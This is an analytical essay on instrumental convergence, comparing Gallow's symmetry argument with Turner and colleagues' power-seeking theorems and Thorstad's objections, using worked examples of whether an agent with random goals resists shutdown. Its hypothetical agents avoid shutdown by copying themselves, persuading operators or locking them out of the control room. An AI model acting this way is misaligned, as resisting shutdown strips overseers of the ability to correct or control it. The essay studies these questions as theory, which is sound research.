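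But this means that the agent's utility for a dry town under one plan is independent of its utility for a dry town under another. If we instead give the two utilities in each pair a correlation of 0.99, the uncertain plan is optimal only about 0.4% of the time. The prior is still symmetric about the mean and the decision is still grand-world, but the result is almost the same as in the small-world version, where the uncertain plan was never optimal.

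Independence also makes a plan's chance of being optimal depend on chance events that an agent would probably ignore. Suppose three plans leave the same amount to chance, so each is optimal a third of the time. Now add to one of them a coin toss in an empty room, where nobody will ever see the result. Every outcome of that plan splits into two equally likely versions with independent utilities, and the plan's chance of being optimal drops to 30.4%. After ten such tosses, it is 25.0%. An agent's choice seems very unlikely to depend on these tosses, so readers who objected to independence have a much stronger case against this bias than against pairwise equality.

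### Does the bias favour survival?

Gallow doesn't think the bias gives Bostrom much support. He sees no straightforward connection between how much a plan leaves to chance and whether it protects the agent's life. He argues that if an agent is highly novel and disruptive, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it. An agent that enhances its own cognition may also leave more to chance, because it won't know what it will choose afterwards.

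In the comments on Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, one reader suggested that the bias would favour self-preservation, acquiring resources and eliminating other agents, since a world with fewer agents would be more predictable. Gallow replied that the bias depends on how predictable the whole of history is if the agent follows the plan. Even if the world would be more predictable without humans, a plan to eliminate them could depend at various stages on how they responded, which might be very hard to predict. He accepted that the bias may favour survival in some decisions, but thought it makes self-destruction somewhat more likely in many others.

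Gallow's remark about disruptive agents assumes that the agent itself can't predict the disruption, because the probabilities in a plan's lottery are the agent's own. But an agent can surprise everyone else and still have a good idea of where its plan will lead. If it can bring about a particular outcome with a probability of 90%, the standard deviation of that plan's expected utility is at least 0.9 × s. If the operators switch it off, the future may depend on people whose decisions it can't foresee, so shutdown could leave far more to chance than survival. No agent could control every detail of history to this degree, so the example is more realistic if the outcomes are fairly coarse. Even so, Gallow's claim is more plausible for an agent that can't control the events it sets off than for one that can.

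Proposition 4 also assumes that the observer expects the agent to feel equally strongly about every outcome, which pairwise equality does not require. Suppose the observer thinks the pumping agent feels more strongly, whether for or against, about futures in which it still exists. If the utilities of the four survival outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the standard deviation of the survival plan's expected utility rises from 0.5 to 1. Each of the three plans is then optimal a third of the time. If the agent's feelings about those futures were stronger still, survival would be both the plan it was most likely to choose and the one it was most likely to rank last.

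*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) interprets Gallow as showing that we can't establish that agents will seek power in any problematic sense without more substantive assumptions about their nature and motivations. We would also need such assumptions to predict that they will accept shutdown. To derive that prediction from the bias towards predictable plans, we would have to know how much each plan leaves to chance and how the agent's attitudes to different outcomes are related.

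We can also compare survival with death without asking how predictable any particular plan is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that death leaves an agent with a single lottery, because it can do nothing further. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other lotteries to choose from. Tarsney concludes that, with a little idealisation, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose survival than death. This conclusion holds even if some survival plans leave a lot to chance, because a survivor need not follow them. But the argument treats a world in which the agent is dead and a world in which it is alive and does nothing as the same outcome, which is possible only in a small-world decision.

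## Does the symmetry carry over to all the plans in which the agent survives?

Pairwise equality compares one survival plan with one rival, but someone who asks whether an agent will try to survive usually means by any plan at all. The pumping agent could survive by copying itself to another machine, talking the operators out of the shutdown, or locking them out of the control room, and in each case it could go on to do many different things. If it lets them switch it off tonight, it makes no further choices. The agent therefore survives in a large group of plans, while there may be only one in which it lets the operators switch it off tonight. The main objection to the symmetry argument is that even odds between single plans do not give even odds between groups of plans.

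### One shutdown outcome and nine survival outcomes

Suppose the agent can bring about any one of ten outcomes with certainty. In one of them the operators have switched it off, and in the other nine it is still running. The observer treats the ten utilities as independent draws from the same normal distribution, so the prior meets all of Gallow's conditions. For any two outcomes, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But each of the ten has a 10% chance of being the best, and the agent is still running in nine of them, so there is a 90% chance that it does best by surviving.

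Shutdown is exactly as likely to be the best outcome as any one of the nine survival outcomes. But the agent prefers to survive if any of those nine is best, and since only one outcome can be best, their probabilities add up.

The reflection proof stops working here because most of the utility functions that favour survival have a mirror image that also favours survival. Reflection reverses the agent's ranking of the ten outcomes, so it pairs every utility function that puts shutdown first with one that puts shutdown last. Each of these cases has a probability of 10%. In the remaining 80%, shutdown ranks from second to ninth both before and after reflection, so the agent prefers to survive under both functions, although its favourite outcome changes.

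With ninety-nine survival outcomes the figure rises to 99%, and with k it is k/(k + 1). This holds for any permutation-invariant prior under which ties have probability zero, even if the utilities aren't independent or symmetric about the mean. Theorems about *orbits*, the sets of utility functions we get by rearranging one function's utilities among the outcomes, generalise this fact.

The nine outcomes make survival more likely to be optimal only because the agent can choose among them. If it survived but then ended up in one of the nine at random, survival would be a single plan, and its expected utility would be the average of the nine utilities instead of the highest. By pairwise equality, its chance of beating shutdown would then be 50% again. Shutdown can also lead to many different futures, but an agent that no longer exists can't choose among them, so shutdown's expected utility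 is the average of their utilities.

If shutdown is a single plan in a decision of this kind, pairwise equality gives each survival plan a 50% chance of beating it. The best survival plan does at least as well as any other, so survival has at least a 50% chance of being optimal. Adding survival plans can raise this chance but not lower it.

### Gallow's game of taking or waiting

Gallow accepts the mechanism behind this objection, and his paper contains a version of it. In a game he calls Take or Wait, an agent is offered one of a large collection of prizes each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. He stipulates that the outcomes record only the agent's choices and the prize it gets, so every plan leaves equally little to chance. Gallow concludes that if the agent's desires are sampled normally, it is "incredibly likely to wait on day 1", because only one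 plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting.

Suppose the agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and has to take the last one if it has refused the rest. Then nine of its ten plans begin by waiting, and the agent waits on the first day with 90% probability. If we call the first prize "shutdown", this is the same as the earlier example with ten outcomes.

Gallow concludes from the game that, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that allow it more choices later. He denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival, because the option that allows more choices can also be the one that risks death, as in a game of Russian roulette where only players who keep pulling the trigger get to choose again. So he and his critics agree that this makes the agent more likely to choose survival when survival gives it more to choose from,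 but they disagree about how often it does.

### Planning ahead and deciding step by step

As Gallow points out, a resolute chooser sticks to its initial plan, so it chooses only once, among whole plans, even when a decision has several stages. Pairwise equality therefore applies to any two plans. A sophisticated chooser first predicts what its later self will want to do, then decides what to do now accordingly.

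Gallow illustrates the difference with an agent that wants only paperclips. It first chooses whether to give up 90 paperclips, and later whether to give up 1. An infallible predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would give up the 1. The agent learns the prediction before its second choice unless it gave up the 90. Gallow assumes that the agent follows evidential decision theory, so it chooses whatever it would be most glad to learn it had chosen.

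The best plan is to refuse to pay 90 paperclips to stay ignorant of the prediction, and then to pay 1 paperclip, which leaves the agent with 99. A resolute chooser does this. But once the agent knows the prediction, paying the 1 looks like a pure loss. A sophisticated chooser foresees that its later self will refuse, so it expects to end up with nothing if it doesn't pay the 90. It therefore pays the 90, expecting that its later self, not knowing the prediction, will pay the 1 as well and be left with 100 − 91 = 9 paperclips.

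An agent that can bind its later self to a plan behaves just like a resolute chooser. Gallow thinks the bias towards having more choices affects both resolute and sophisticated choosers, though for different reasons. A resolute chooser is likely to wait on the first day because most plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated chooser is likely to wait because it compares the first prize with the best of all the later ones. Gallow sees no reason to expect the effect to be the same size in both cases.

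In Take or Wait, however, it is exactly the same size. Both agents wait unless the first prize is the one they like best. The same holds in any ordinary decision tree, by which we can mean one where the agent's utility function stays the same, it forgets nothing, and the probability of each chance event depends on what it has done and not on a prediction of what it will do. Given the agent's first move, we can then write the expected utility of a plan as

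EU(plan) = Σ P(s) × EU(what the plan does from s onwards)

where s runs over the situations the agent may be in when it next has to choose. Changing what the plan does in one situation leaves all the other terms alone. So the best plan must contain the best continuation from every situation the agent might actually reach, and this is what a sophisticated chooser finds by working backwards. Apart from ties, the two agents make the same choices.

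Suppose the pumping agent can comply with the shutdown, for a utility of 2, or copy itself. There is an 80% chance that nobody notices the copy, and the agent can then pump (9) or flood the station (4). Otherwise the operators find the copy, and the agent can resist (1) or give up (3). Of the four plans that begin with copying, the best is to pump if nobody notices and give up if somebody does, which has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. A sophisticated chooser predicts that its later self will make these same choices, so it also values copying at 7.8.

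If we draw the five utilities independently from the same normal distribution, both kinds of agent copy themselves about 68% of the time. Four of the five plans begin with copying, so counting plans would suggest 80%. Counting exaggerates the effect because the plans' outcomes depend partly on chance and overlap. For example, two of the plans can both lead to the outcome in which nobody notices and the station keeps pumping.

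This overlap also limits Gallow's Propositions 4 and 5, which apply only to grand-world decisions. Plans with the same beginning will often share outcomes, unless the outcomes also include what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. Pairwise equality holds for overlapping plans too, so it carries over to decisions with several stages, but it still concerns only two plans at a time.

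### Keeping one's desires

Gallow thinks his model supports only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals unchanged. His example has the same structure as Take or Wait. An agent can keep its present desires or adopt new ones, and then it chooses between two prizes, a and b. If it adopts the new desires, it will certainly choose a, and if it keeps its present ones, it will choose whichever prize it now prefers.

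If the agent cares only about the prize, it can't lose by keeping its desires. Half the time it prefers b, which it can get only by keeping its desires. The rest of the time it prefers a, which it will get whether or not it keeps them.

Gallow also considers an agent that may care whether its desires change. It can then bring about three outcomes: it keeps its desires and gets a, it keeps its desires and gets b, or it changes its desires and gets a. Keeping its desires is best if either of the first two outcomes has the highest utility. He concludes that the probability of this is more than 50%. If the three utilities are independent and have the same continuous distribution, the probability is 2/3.

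The figure changes if the utilities are correlated. Suppose the agent cares a great deal about the prize and hardly at all about whether its desires change. Getting a has almost the same utility with the old desires as with the new ones. The agent keeps its desires whenever it prefers b, which is half the time, and in about half of the remaining cases, so the probability approaches 3/4. If instead it hardly cares about the prize, the two outcomes in which it keeps its desires have almost the same utility, so having both available adds little and the probability approaches 1/2.

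In other decisions, an agent can keep its goal only by failing to achieve it. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button gives it the goal of pressing the other one. The agent could keep its present goal by pressing only the right button, but then it would never press the left one.

The result about desires does not carry over to survival. In the comments on his draft, Gallow said that he had found a bias towards not wanting one's desires to change, but not towards wanting to retain them. The two differ when an agent dies, because it does not retain its desires but has not changed them.

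Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take any means that rationality requires of it, which they call the timing problem. The dispute seems to be about what rationality demands, not about Gallow's probabilities. Gallow's agent ranks the three outcomes before it changes anything, using the utility function it has at that moment. If it ranks keeping its desires higher and changes them anyway, it has picked a plan with lower expected utility. Someone who thinks this agent has done nothing irrational must reject Gallow's assumption that a rational agent maximises expected utility as measured by its current utility function.

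### Gallow's exchange with Jeremy Gillen

Jeremy Gillen was the critic in the forum discussion who said that instrumental convergence is about groups of plans. He argued first that Gallow's results for one-off decisions are beside the point, because an agent pursues things like technology and resources to put itself in a better position later. He proposed a more realistic model, with a million time steps and a world whose state consists of a thousand real numbers. The agent can make small edits to these numbers, or it can spend time on actions that give it more control later, which correspond to improving its intelligence, developing technology or acquiring resources. Its utility function is drawn at random from a Gaussian process over entire histories of this world. Gillen thought it clear that the vast majority of such agents would first acquire more control and then use it.

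Gallow replied that he was "not at all confident" about what would happen in that decision, though he was confident that, for any two plans, each would be equally likely to be preferred to the other. He saw two opposing biases. If an early action gives the agent more choices later, then more plans begin with it, so one of them is more likely to be best. But those plans are somewhat less predictable, and his Proposition 4 counts against plans that leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

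A group of survival plans is at least as likely as a single shutdown plan to include the optimal plan, however unpredictable the survival plans are. Suppose there is one shutdown plan with a certain outcome and nine survival plans that have no outcomes in common, and the utilities of all the outcomes are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. If each survival plan has a certain outcome, survival is optimal 90% of the time. If each has four equally likely outcomes, the figure is about 76%, and if each has a hundred, it is about 56%. The figure approaches 50% as the survival plans leave more to chance, but it can't fall below 50% because each survival plan on its own has an even chance of beating the shutdown plan.

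This minimum no longer applies if there are several shutdown plans. Imagine an agent with three shutdown plans, whose outcomes are certain, and nine survival plans, which each have a hundred equally likely outcomes. Survival is optimal for this agent only about 18% of the time, although three quarters of its plans are survival plans. Gillen's model also has many shutdown plans and many survival plans, so Gallow had good reason to be unsure which bias would be stronger there.

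Gillen accepted that Proposition 3 is correct but denied that it settles the matter, in an answer that also appears in Gallow's *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*. He compared a sequence of a million small edits with one that begins with "improve-technology" and continues with 999,999 amplified edits. An observer who knows nothing of the agent's desires should think the agent equally likely to prefer either sequence. Yet almost all of the *optimal* sequences could begin with "improve-technology". Gillen pointed out that these two claims are compatible, and that only the second is what people mean by instrumental convergence.

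He also changed the example so that neither of Gallow's biases would apply. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, so no plan leaves anything to chance, and improving its technology doesn't give it more actions to choose from. An edit can raise or lower any one of the thousand numbers by 0.01 before the improvement and by 0.1 after it. Gillen added that the result depends "a little" on how we distribute probability over desires.

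The chance that the best sequence begins with improving technology depends heavily on how many sequences begin that way. At each step the agent has 2,000 possible edits, since it can raise or lower any of a thousand numbers. If it never improves its technology, it can choose among 2,000^1,000,000 sequences. If it begins with the improvement, it has one step fewer for edits, which leaves 2,000^999,999 sequences. Suppose these are its only two options, and that every sequence has an independent utility from the same continuous distribution, as it could under Gallow's prior over complete histories. Each sequence is then equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best one begins with "improve-technology" is 1 in 2,001, or about 0.05%.

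We get the opposite result if the agent cares only about the final state of the world and tends to like similar states about equally. A million small edits can shift the thousand numbers by at most 10,000 in total, while 999,999 amplified edits can shift them by almost 100,000. If the agent's utility rises steadily in some direction, it can get about ten times as far in that direction by improving its technology first. The observer doesn't need to know which direction. So Gillen's conclusion can be right even though the improvement slightly reduces the number of sequences, but he needs a prior that suitably correlates the utilities of similar outcomes, like the Gaussian process in his original model.

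### Correlation and reach

A simpler example shows the effect without any difference in numbers. Four outcomes lie along a line, at −10, −1, +1 and +10. The observer knows that the agent's utility either rises or falls steadily from left to right, and thinks both equally likely.

| Outcome | Utility if it rises | Utility if it falls |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | +10 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 |
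| +10 | +10 | −10 |

The two utility functions are reflections of each other about a mean of zero, so this prior is symmetric about the mean. For any two of the four outcomes, one function favours the first and the other favours the second, so pairwise equality holds. But if we divide the outcomes into two equal groups, the near ones at −1 and +1 and the far ones at −10 and +10, the best outcome is always in the far group. If we had instead drawn the four utilities independently from a single continuous distribution, each group would have contained the best outcome half the time.

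Suppose that if the agent lets the operators switch it off at the end of the day, it has time for only one small adjustment to the station and can reach only the two near outcomes. If it survives, it has time for a large adjustment and can reach only the two far outcomes. The agent will always choose to survive, because surviving lets it go further in whichever direction it wants. This is true even though there are as many shutdown plans as survival plans, and each survival plan is as likely to be worse than any given shutdown plan as better.

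The example also depends on the kind of correlation. Suppose instead that the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to want the outcome as close to zero or as far from zero as possible. This prior is also symmetric about the mean and satisfies pairwise equality, though the agent is now always indifferent between −1 and +1 and between −10 and +10. But the best outcomes are near ones half the time and far ones half the time, so greater reach gives survival no advantage. This agent might want to change the world as little as possible, while the agent in the original example always wants to push things further in one direction or the other.

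Correlation can also make a large group of outcomes less valuable. In the calculation with nine survival outcomes, we treated their utilities as independent, but the nine might differ only in the colour of the pumping station's door. In the table below, all ten utilities are jointly normal with the same mean and standard deviation, and the nine survival utilities are correlated with one another but not with the utility of shutdown.

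| Correlation between any two survival outcomes | Chance that the best outcome is a survival outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 54% |

The agent has nine ways to survive in every row, and each has a 50% chance of being better than shutdown. As their utilities become more strongly correlated, the best of the nine is better than the others by a smaller margin. At a correlation of 0.99, having nine options is little better than having one. To show that the agent is almost certain to prefer survival, an observer who lists a million ways for it to survive would therefore also have to show that it is likely to care about the differences between them.

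### Does Gallow's claim about survival follow?

Near the start of his paper, Gallow writes that if an agent's desires are random, we should not give "better than even odds" that it will make choices that promote its survival. If this is a claim about every decision an agent could face, the example with ten outcomes refutes it. The prior in that example meets all of his conditions, and the odds in favour of survival are nine to one.

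Gallow warns that Proposition 3 settles how likely each plan is to be the best only when there are just two. If there is one shutdown plan and more than one survival plan, the proposition implies that the odds of a survival plan being the best are at least even, and better than even if the extra survival plans have some chance of being the best. The odds would rise above even unless other shutdown plans offset the extra survival plans or the extra plans added nothing that the agent could want.

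Part of the trouble is that Gallow's threshold for a convergent means, a probability above 1/n, depends on which n options we count. In the example with ten outcomes, if we count whole plans, each has a probability of exactly 1/10, so none is convergent. If we count what the agent can do first, the only options are "comply" and "survive", and survival has a probability of 90%, which is above the threshold of 50%. Gillen suggested in the forum discussion that the definition should count initial actions. This seems right, since an observer who wants to forecast whether an agent will resist being switched off tonight doesn't need to know what it will do next year. Gallow also counts initial actions when he asks whether the agent in Take or Wait will wait on the first day and whether an agent will keep its desires now, and he finds a bias in both cases.

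Gallow could fairly make a weaker claim, that no one has shown an agent to be more likely than not to favour survival across decisions in general. Working out that likelihood would require assigning probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, which Gallow doesn't do because he knows of no natural way to. But for the same reason, he can't say that the odds are even or worse.

At the end of the paper, Gallow says only that, for most of the items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue them than not. This is true of survival, since a decision between one survival plan and one shutdown plan is an example. But Bostrom claims only that agents are likely to pursue these things in a wide range of situations, which allows for exceptions. To refute him, Gallow would have to show that it is uncommon for survival to give an agent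 more plans to choose from, or plans with greater reach.

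## What follows if outcomes can be interchanged?

Gallow's argument inverts the agent's utility function. We can instead reassign the agent's utilities to different outcomes, so that a flooded station gets the utility that an idle one had. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no more reason to expect the old assignment than the new one. This is also a symmetry, but it supports the thesis that Gallow attacks. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses it to prove that in many environments where an agent can shut down, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals.

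### The model

They work with *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training agents with rewards). Each has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and a *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount rate* γ lies between 0 and 1.

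In the terms used so far, the states are outcomes, the reward function is a utility function and a policy is a plan. A policy also produces something like a lottery over states. If we count the agent's expected visits to each state, discount the later ones and multiply by 1 − γ, the results add up to 1, as probabilities do. Apart from a constant factor, the value of a policy is the average reward of the states, weighted by these numbers.

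Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best policy from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent can no longer influence. The expectation is over the prior on reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the mean of one draw. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the current state's power is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws.

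An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action gives the agent access to three final states and has a power of 3/4. Another leads more directly to two of those three states and has a power of 2/3. The second action is optimal twice as often, because the first is a detour unless the agent wants the final state that only the first can reach. Predicting what agents will do therefore requires the theorem about optimal choices, which is not stated in terms of power.

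### Six ways to assign three utilities

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, which together form an orbit:

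| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Death |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Death |

Death is best in two of the rows, and survival is best in the other four. If we take a row in which death is best and swap death's utility with that of the cherry or the apple, survival becomes best. Making each swap in both rows gives four different rows.

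### The copy condition

The general theorem compares two options, each of which makes a set of lotteries available to the agent. One set *contains a copy* of the other if we can swap some of the outcomes in pairs, leaving the rest alone, so that every lottery in the second set turns into a lottery in the first. Swapping death with the cherry turns certain death into a certain cherry, so Pac-Man's survival set contains a copy of his death set. For simplicity, we can call the set that contains the copy the larger one. The proof then has three steps:

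1. Take a utility function that favours the smaller set. Its best lottery there is worth b, and its best lottery in the larger set is worth only a.
2. Swap the utilities of the paired outcomes. The copy now offers what the smaller set used to offer, so the larger set contains a lottery worth b.
3. The smaller set now offers what the copy used to offer, which was worth at most a. The new utility function therefore favours the larger set.

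Applying the swap twice gives back the original function, so no two functions can have the same partner. So in every orbit, at least as many utility functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If we include ties, the larger set is at least as good for at least half of the orbit. When the agent also has options outside the two sets, the swap must leave its full menu of lotteries unchanged. Otherwise, the swap could make some third option the best one.

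The swaps must go in pairs because the third step needs the smaller set to take over the copy's utilities. Suppose lottery A gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and lottery B gives the same outcomes 30%, 10% and 60%. We can turn A into B by moving every probability round one place, but no swap in pairs exchanges them. Under the exponential prior, which is permutation-invariant, the agent still prefers A about 55% of the time.

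### More copies

Turner and Tadepalli proved that a larger number of copies guarantees a larger majority, which Turner and colleagues had left open. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, and the swap for each copy leaves the other copies in place, then every utility function that favours the smaller set has n partners that favour the larger. The partners are all different, because each swap moves the best lottery into a different copy. So at least n times as many functions favour the larger set as the smaller, and the larger set is at least as good for at least n/(n + 1) of the functions in every orbit. Pac-Man's survival set contains two copies of his death set, which gives the two thirds in the table.

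They apply this to a small environment from the earlier paper. An agent at a junction can enter a terminal state, which it can never leave, or one of two rooms, each with two inner states. It can stay for good in either state of the right-hand room, but in only one state of the left-hand room. The agent wants to maximise its average reward over an infinite future, so only where it ends up matters. Besides the terminal state, it can settle in three states, and each can serve as a copy, so avoiding the terminal state is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit.

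The true share can be higher, because in the left-hand room the agent can also alternate between the two states and collect the average of their rewards. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent avoids the terminal state in about 76.5% of draws. The bound can be far stronger in a richer environment. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

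The theorem applies to any single state in which the agent could settle, not just shutdown. Each such state is one option among many, so the agent will tend to settle elsewhere. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else, though the robot may well cross the centre on its way. It can't cross a terminal state, so to end up elsewhere it must avoid that state altogether.

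### From orbits to probabilities

Turner and colleagues give every member of an orbit the same weight when they speak of "most" reward functions, but they acknowledge that some members may be more likely than others in practice, so a share of an orbit is not yet a probability. An observer who is certain that Pac-Man wants to die will put all the probability on the first two rows of the table, and the other four rows are no reason to change that.

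A permutation-invariant prior makes every member of an orbit equally likely once the observer knows which orbit the agent's utility function belongs to. So within each orbit, and therefore overall, the agent is at least n times as likely to favour the larger set as the smaller. If ties have probability zero, it favours the larger set with a probability of at least n/(n + 1). In the earlier example, where the odds were nine to one in favour of survival, n is 9.

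The same result holds if an observer describes the agent by its preferences rather than its utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility. The axioms require the agent to compare any two lotteries, to rank them consistently and without sudden jumps, and to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. Its utility function is then unique, except that we can multiply it by a positive number or add a constant.

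This freedom does not affect the counting, because each member of an orbit represents a different preference ordering. All members of an orbit have the same highest and lowest utilities, so a change of scale that turned one member into another would have to keep both fixed. Unless the agent is indifferent among all outcomes, the only change of scale that does this leaves every utility the same. The bound of n/(n + 1) therefore applies to orderings too.

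### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli also drop the assumption that the agent chooses the best option. They prove the same tendency for any agent whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. Such agents include those that merely choose better options more often, those that choose the best of a few randomly drawn options, and *satisficers*, which choose at random among all options that are good enough.

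Suppose Pac-Man is a satisficer who accepts any outcome with a utility of at least 3. In the two rows of the table where death has a utility of 0, he is certain to survive. In the other four rows, death is one of two acceptable outcomes, so he has a 50% chance of surviving. He is never more likely to die than to survive, and his average chance of survival over the six rows is two thirds, the same as for an optimiser.

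In this example every rule of this kind gives the same average. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes swaps the probabilities with which the agent chooses them, so over the whole orbit it chooses each outcome a third of the time. Even an agent that picks an outcome at random and then steers towards it survives two thirds of the time, whereas one that picks left or right at random survives only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two agents to someone driving to a randomly chosen destination and someone turning the steering wheel at random.

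The family even includes an *anti-rational* agent, which always chooses the worst option. It also survives in four of the six rows, because the worst outcome in those rows is a survival outcome. The larger set tends to contain the worst outcome for the same reason that it tends to contain the best.

Bostrom argues that agents will try to survive because survival helps them achieve their goals. But in the Pac-Man example, the cherry and the apple are no better than death on average, since all three have an average utility of 5 over the orbit. Survival gives Pac-Man a wider choice, which benefits him only if he chooses well. If he survived and someone else then chose his worst remaining outcome, he would be better off dead in four of the six rows.

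The agent must also be able to act on its goals. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* if suitable changes to its goal redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. The theorem does not apply to an agent that chooses death whatever its utilities are, because that agent is not retargetable. It also does not apply to an agent that is not competent enough to reach the larger set of outcomes. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so increasing the rewards for items in other rooms does not change its behavior. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will make agents more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power.

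### The two symmetries compared

Reflection and permutation are different operations, but a prior can be symmetric under both.

| | Reflection about the mean | Permutation of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | A utility function is as likely as its mirror image | Swapping utilities among outcomes leaves the prior unchanged |
| Two single plans | The agent is as likely to prefer either, whatever their lotteries | The same, if a swap in pairs exchanges their lotteries; otherwise one can have an advantage |
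| Three or more plans | Each plan is as likely to be best as worst, but some can be best more often than others | Two plans are equally likely to be best if a swap exchanges them and leaves the menu unchanged |
| Groups of plans | A group has at least an even chance against a single rival plan; no general result for two groups | A group that contains n copies of another is at least n times as likely to contain the best plan |
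| A prior with only this symmetry | Independent normal utilities with the same mean but different standard deviations | Independent exponential utilities |
| A prior with both | Independent normal utilities with the same mean and standard deviation | The same |

So the two arguments do not contradict each other. Under a prior with both symmetries, Gallow's result about pairs of single plans and Turner's theorem about sets of plans are both true.

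Turner's theorem is also limited because it compares only two sets at a time. Turner and colleagues warn that even if most permutations favour a first option over a second, and most favour the second over a third, most may not rank all three in that order. The two majorities may consist of different permutations.

### Is a majority of permutations the right measure?

David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about behaviour from orbits. He mainly disputes a stronger claim than the one at issue here, that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but some of his objections concern the theorems themselves. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes two ways to read a result that holds for most permutations. If it is a claim about a particular agent, it's irrelevant, because an agent acts only on the utilities it has. It could also be a claim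 about what the agent could easily have wanted, but that assumes designers and training have little influence over which permutation comes about, and this assumption needs an argument.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* uses an agent in the two-room environment to illustrate the problem. The agent values the terminal state at 3, the two inner states on the left at 2, the two on the right at 1 and everything else at 0. There are 1,680 ways to assign these values to the eight states. If the agent maximises its average reward, avoiding the terminal state is strictly best in 1,210 of them, entering it is strictly best in 321, and the two options tie in the remaining 149. Thorstad's agent still shuts itself down, whatever happens under the other assignments.

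He also imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four outcomes, and helping is best in only six. But no one would conclude that this person has a 75% chance of committing a crime, and adding more crimes to the list would not make a crime more likely.

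This is a good objection to treating a share of an orbit as a forecast. It is less damaging to the theorem as an answer to our question, because the observer in the symmetry argument does not know the agent's utilities. A permutation-invariant prior is one way to describe that ignorance, and for an observer with such a prior, the shares are probabilities. Thorstad's examples show that we often know too much about an agent to have that prior. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

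Thorstad's objection also applies to Gallow's argument. Suppose the only outcomes are helping the old lady and robbing her, with utilities of 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives −100 and 1, and so does reflecting them about their midpoint of −49.5. If a decent person could not easily have had these reversed values, then an observer of decent people should reject pairwise equality along with the theorem about orbits. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer Gallow's argument to Turner's.

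### Do real choices contain copies of one another?

Thorstad gives another example, about how we count outcomes. He replaces the single terminal state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything available in the two rooms, so by Turner's theorem most permutations favour entering it.

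He thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, agents can easily be made harmless by offering them a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, they have given up counting states and can no longer infer that agents avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

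We can restate the dilemma in terms of priors. Suppose the agent can settle in any of 27 sheep-counting states in Dreamland or three states outside it. If all 30 utilities are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the agent enters Dreamland 90% of the time. But if the 27 Dreamland utilities are almost perfectly correlated, Dreamland counts as little more than a single state, and the agent enters it a little over 25% of the time. The second prior is much more plausible, and it isn't permutation-invariant, because swapping a Dreamland state with one outside would change which utilities are correlated.

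Thorstad is right that we can't count states without asking how similar they are, but the second half of his dilemma is weaker than he suggests. Under the more plausible prior, the agent still stays out of Dreamland nearly 75% of the time, because the three states outside differ in ways it may care about. The theorem about orbits no longer gives us this figure, but the reason for it is much the same, since the agent has more distinct options outside Dreamland. The objection would fully succeed only if the outcomes of survival were as alike as the sheep-counting states.

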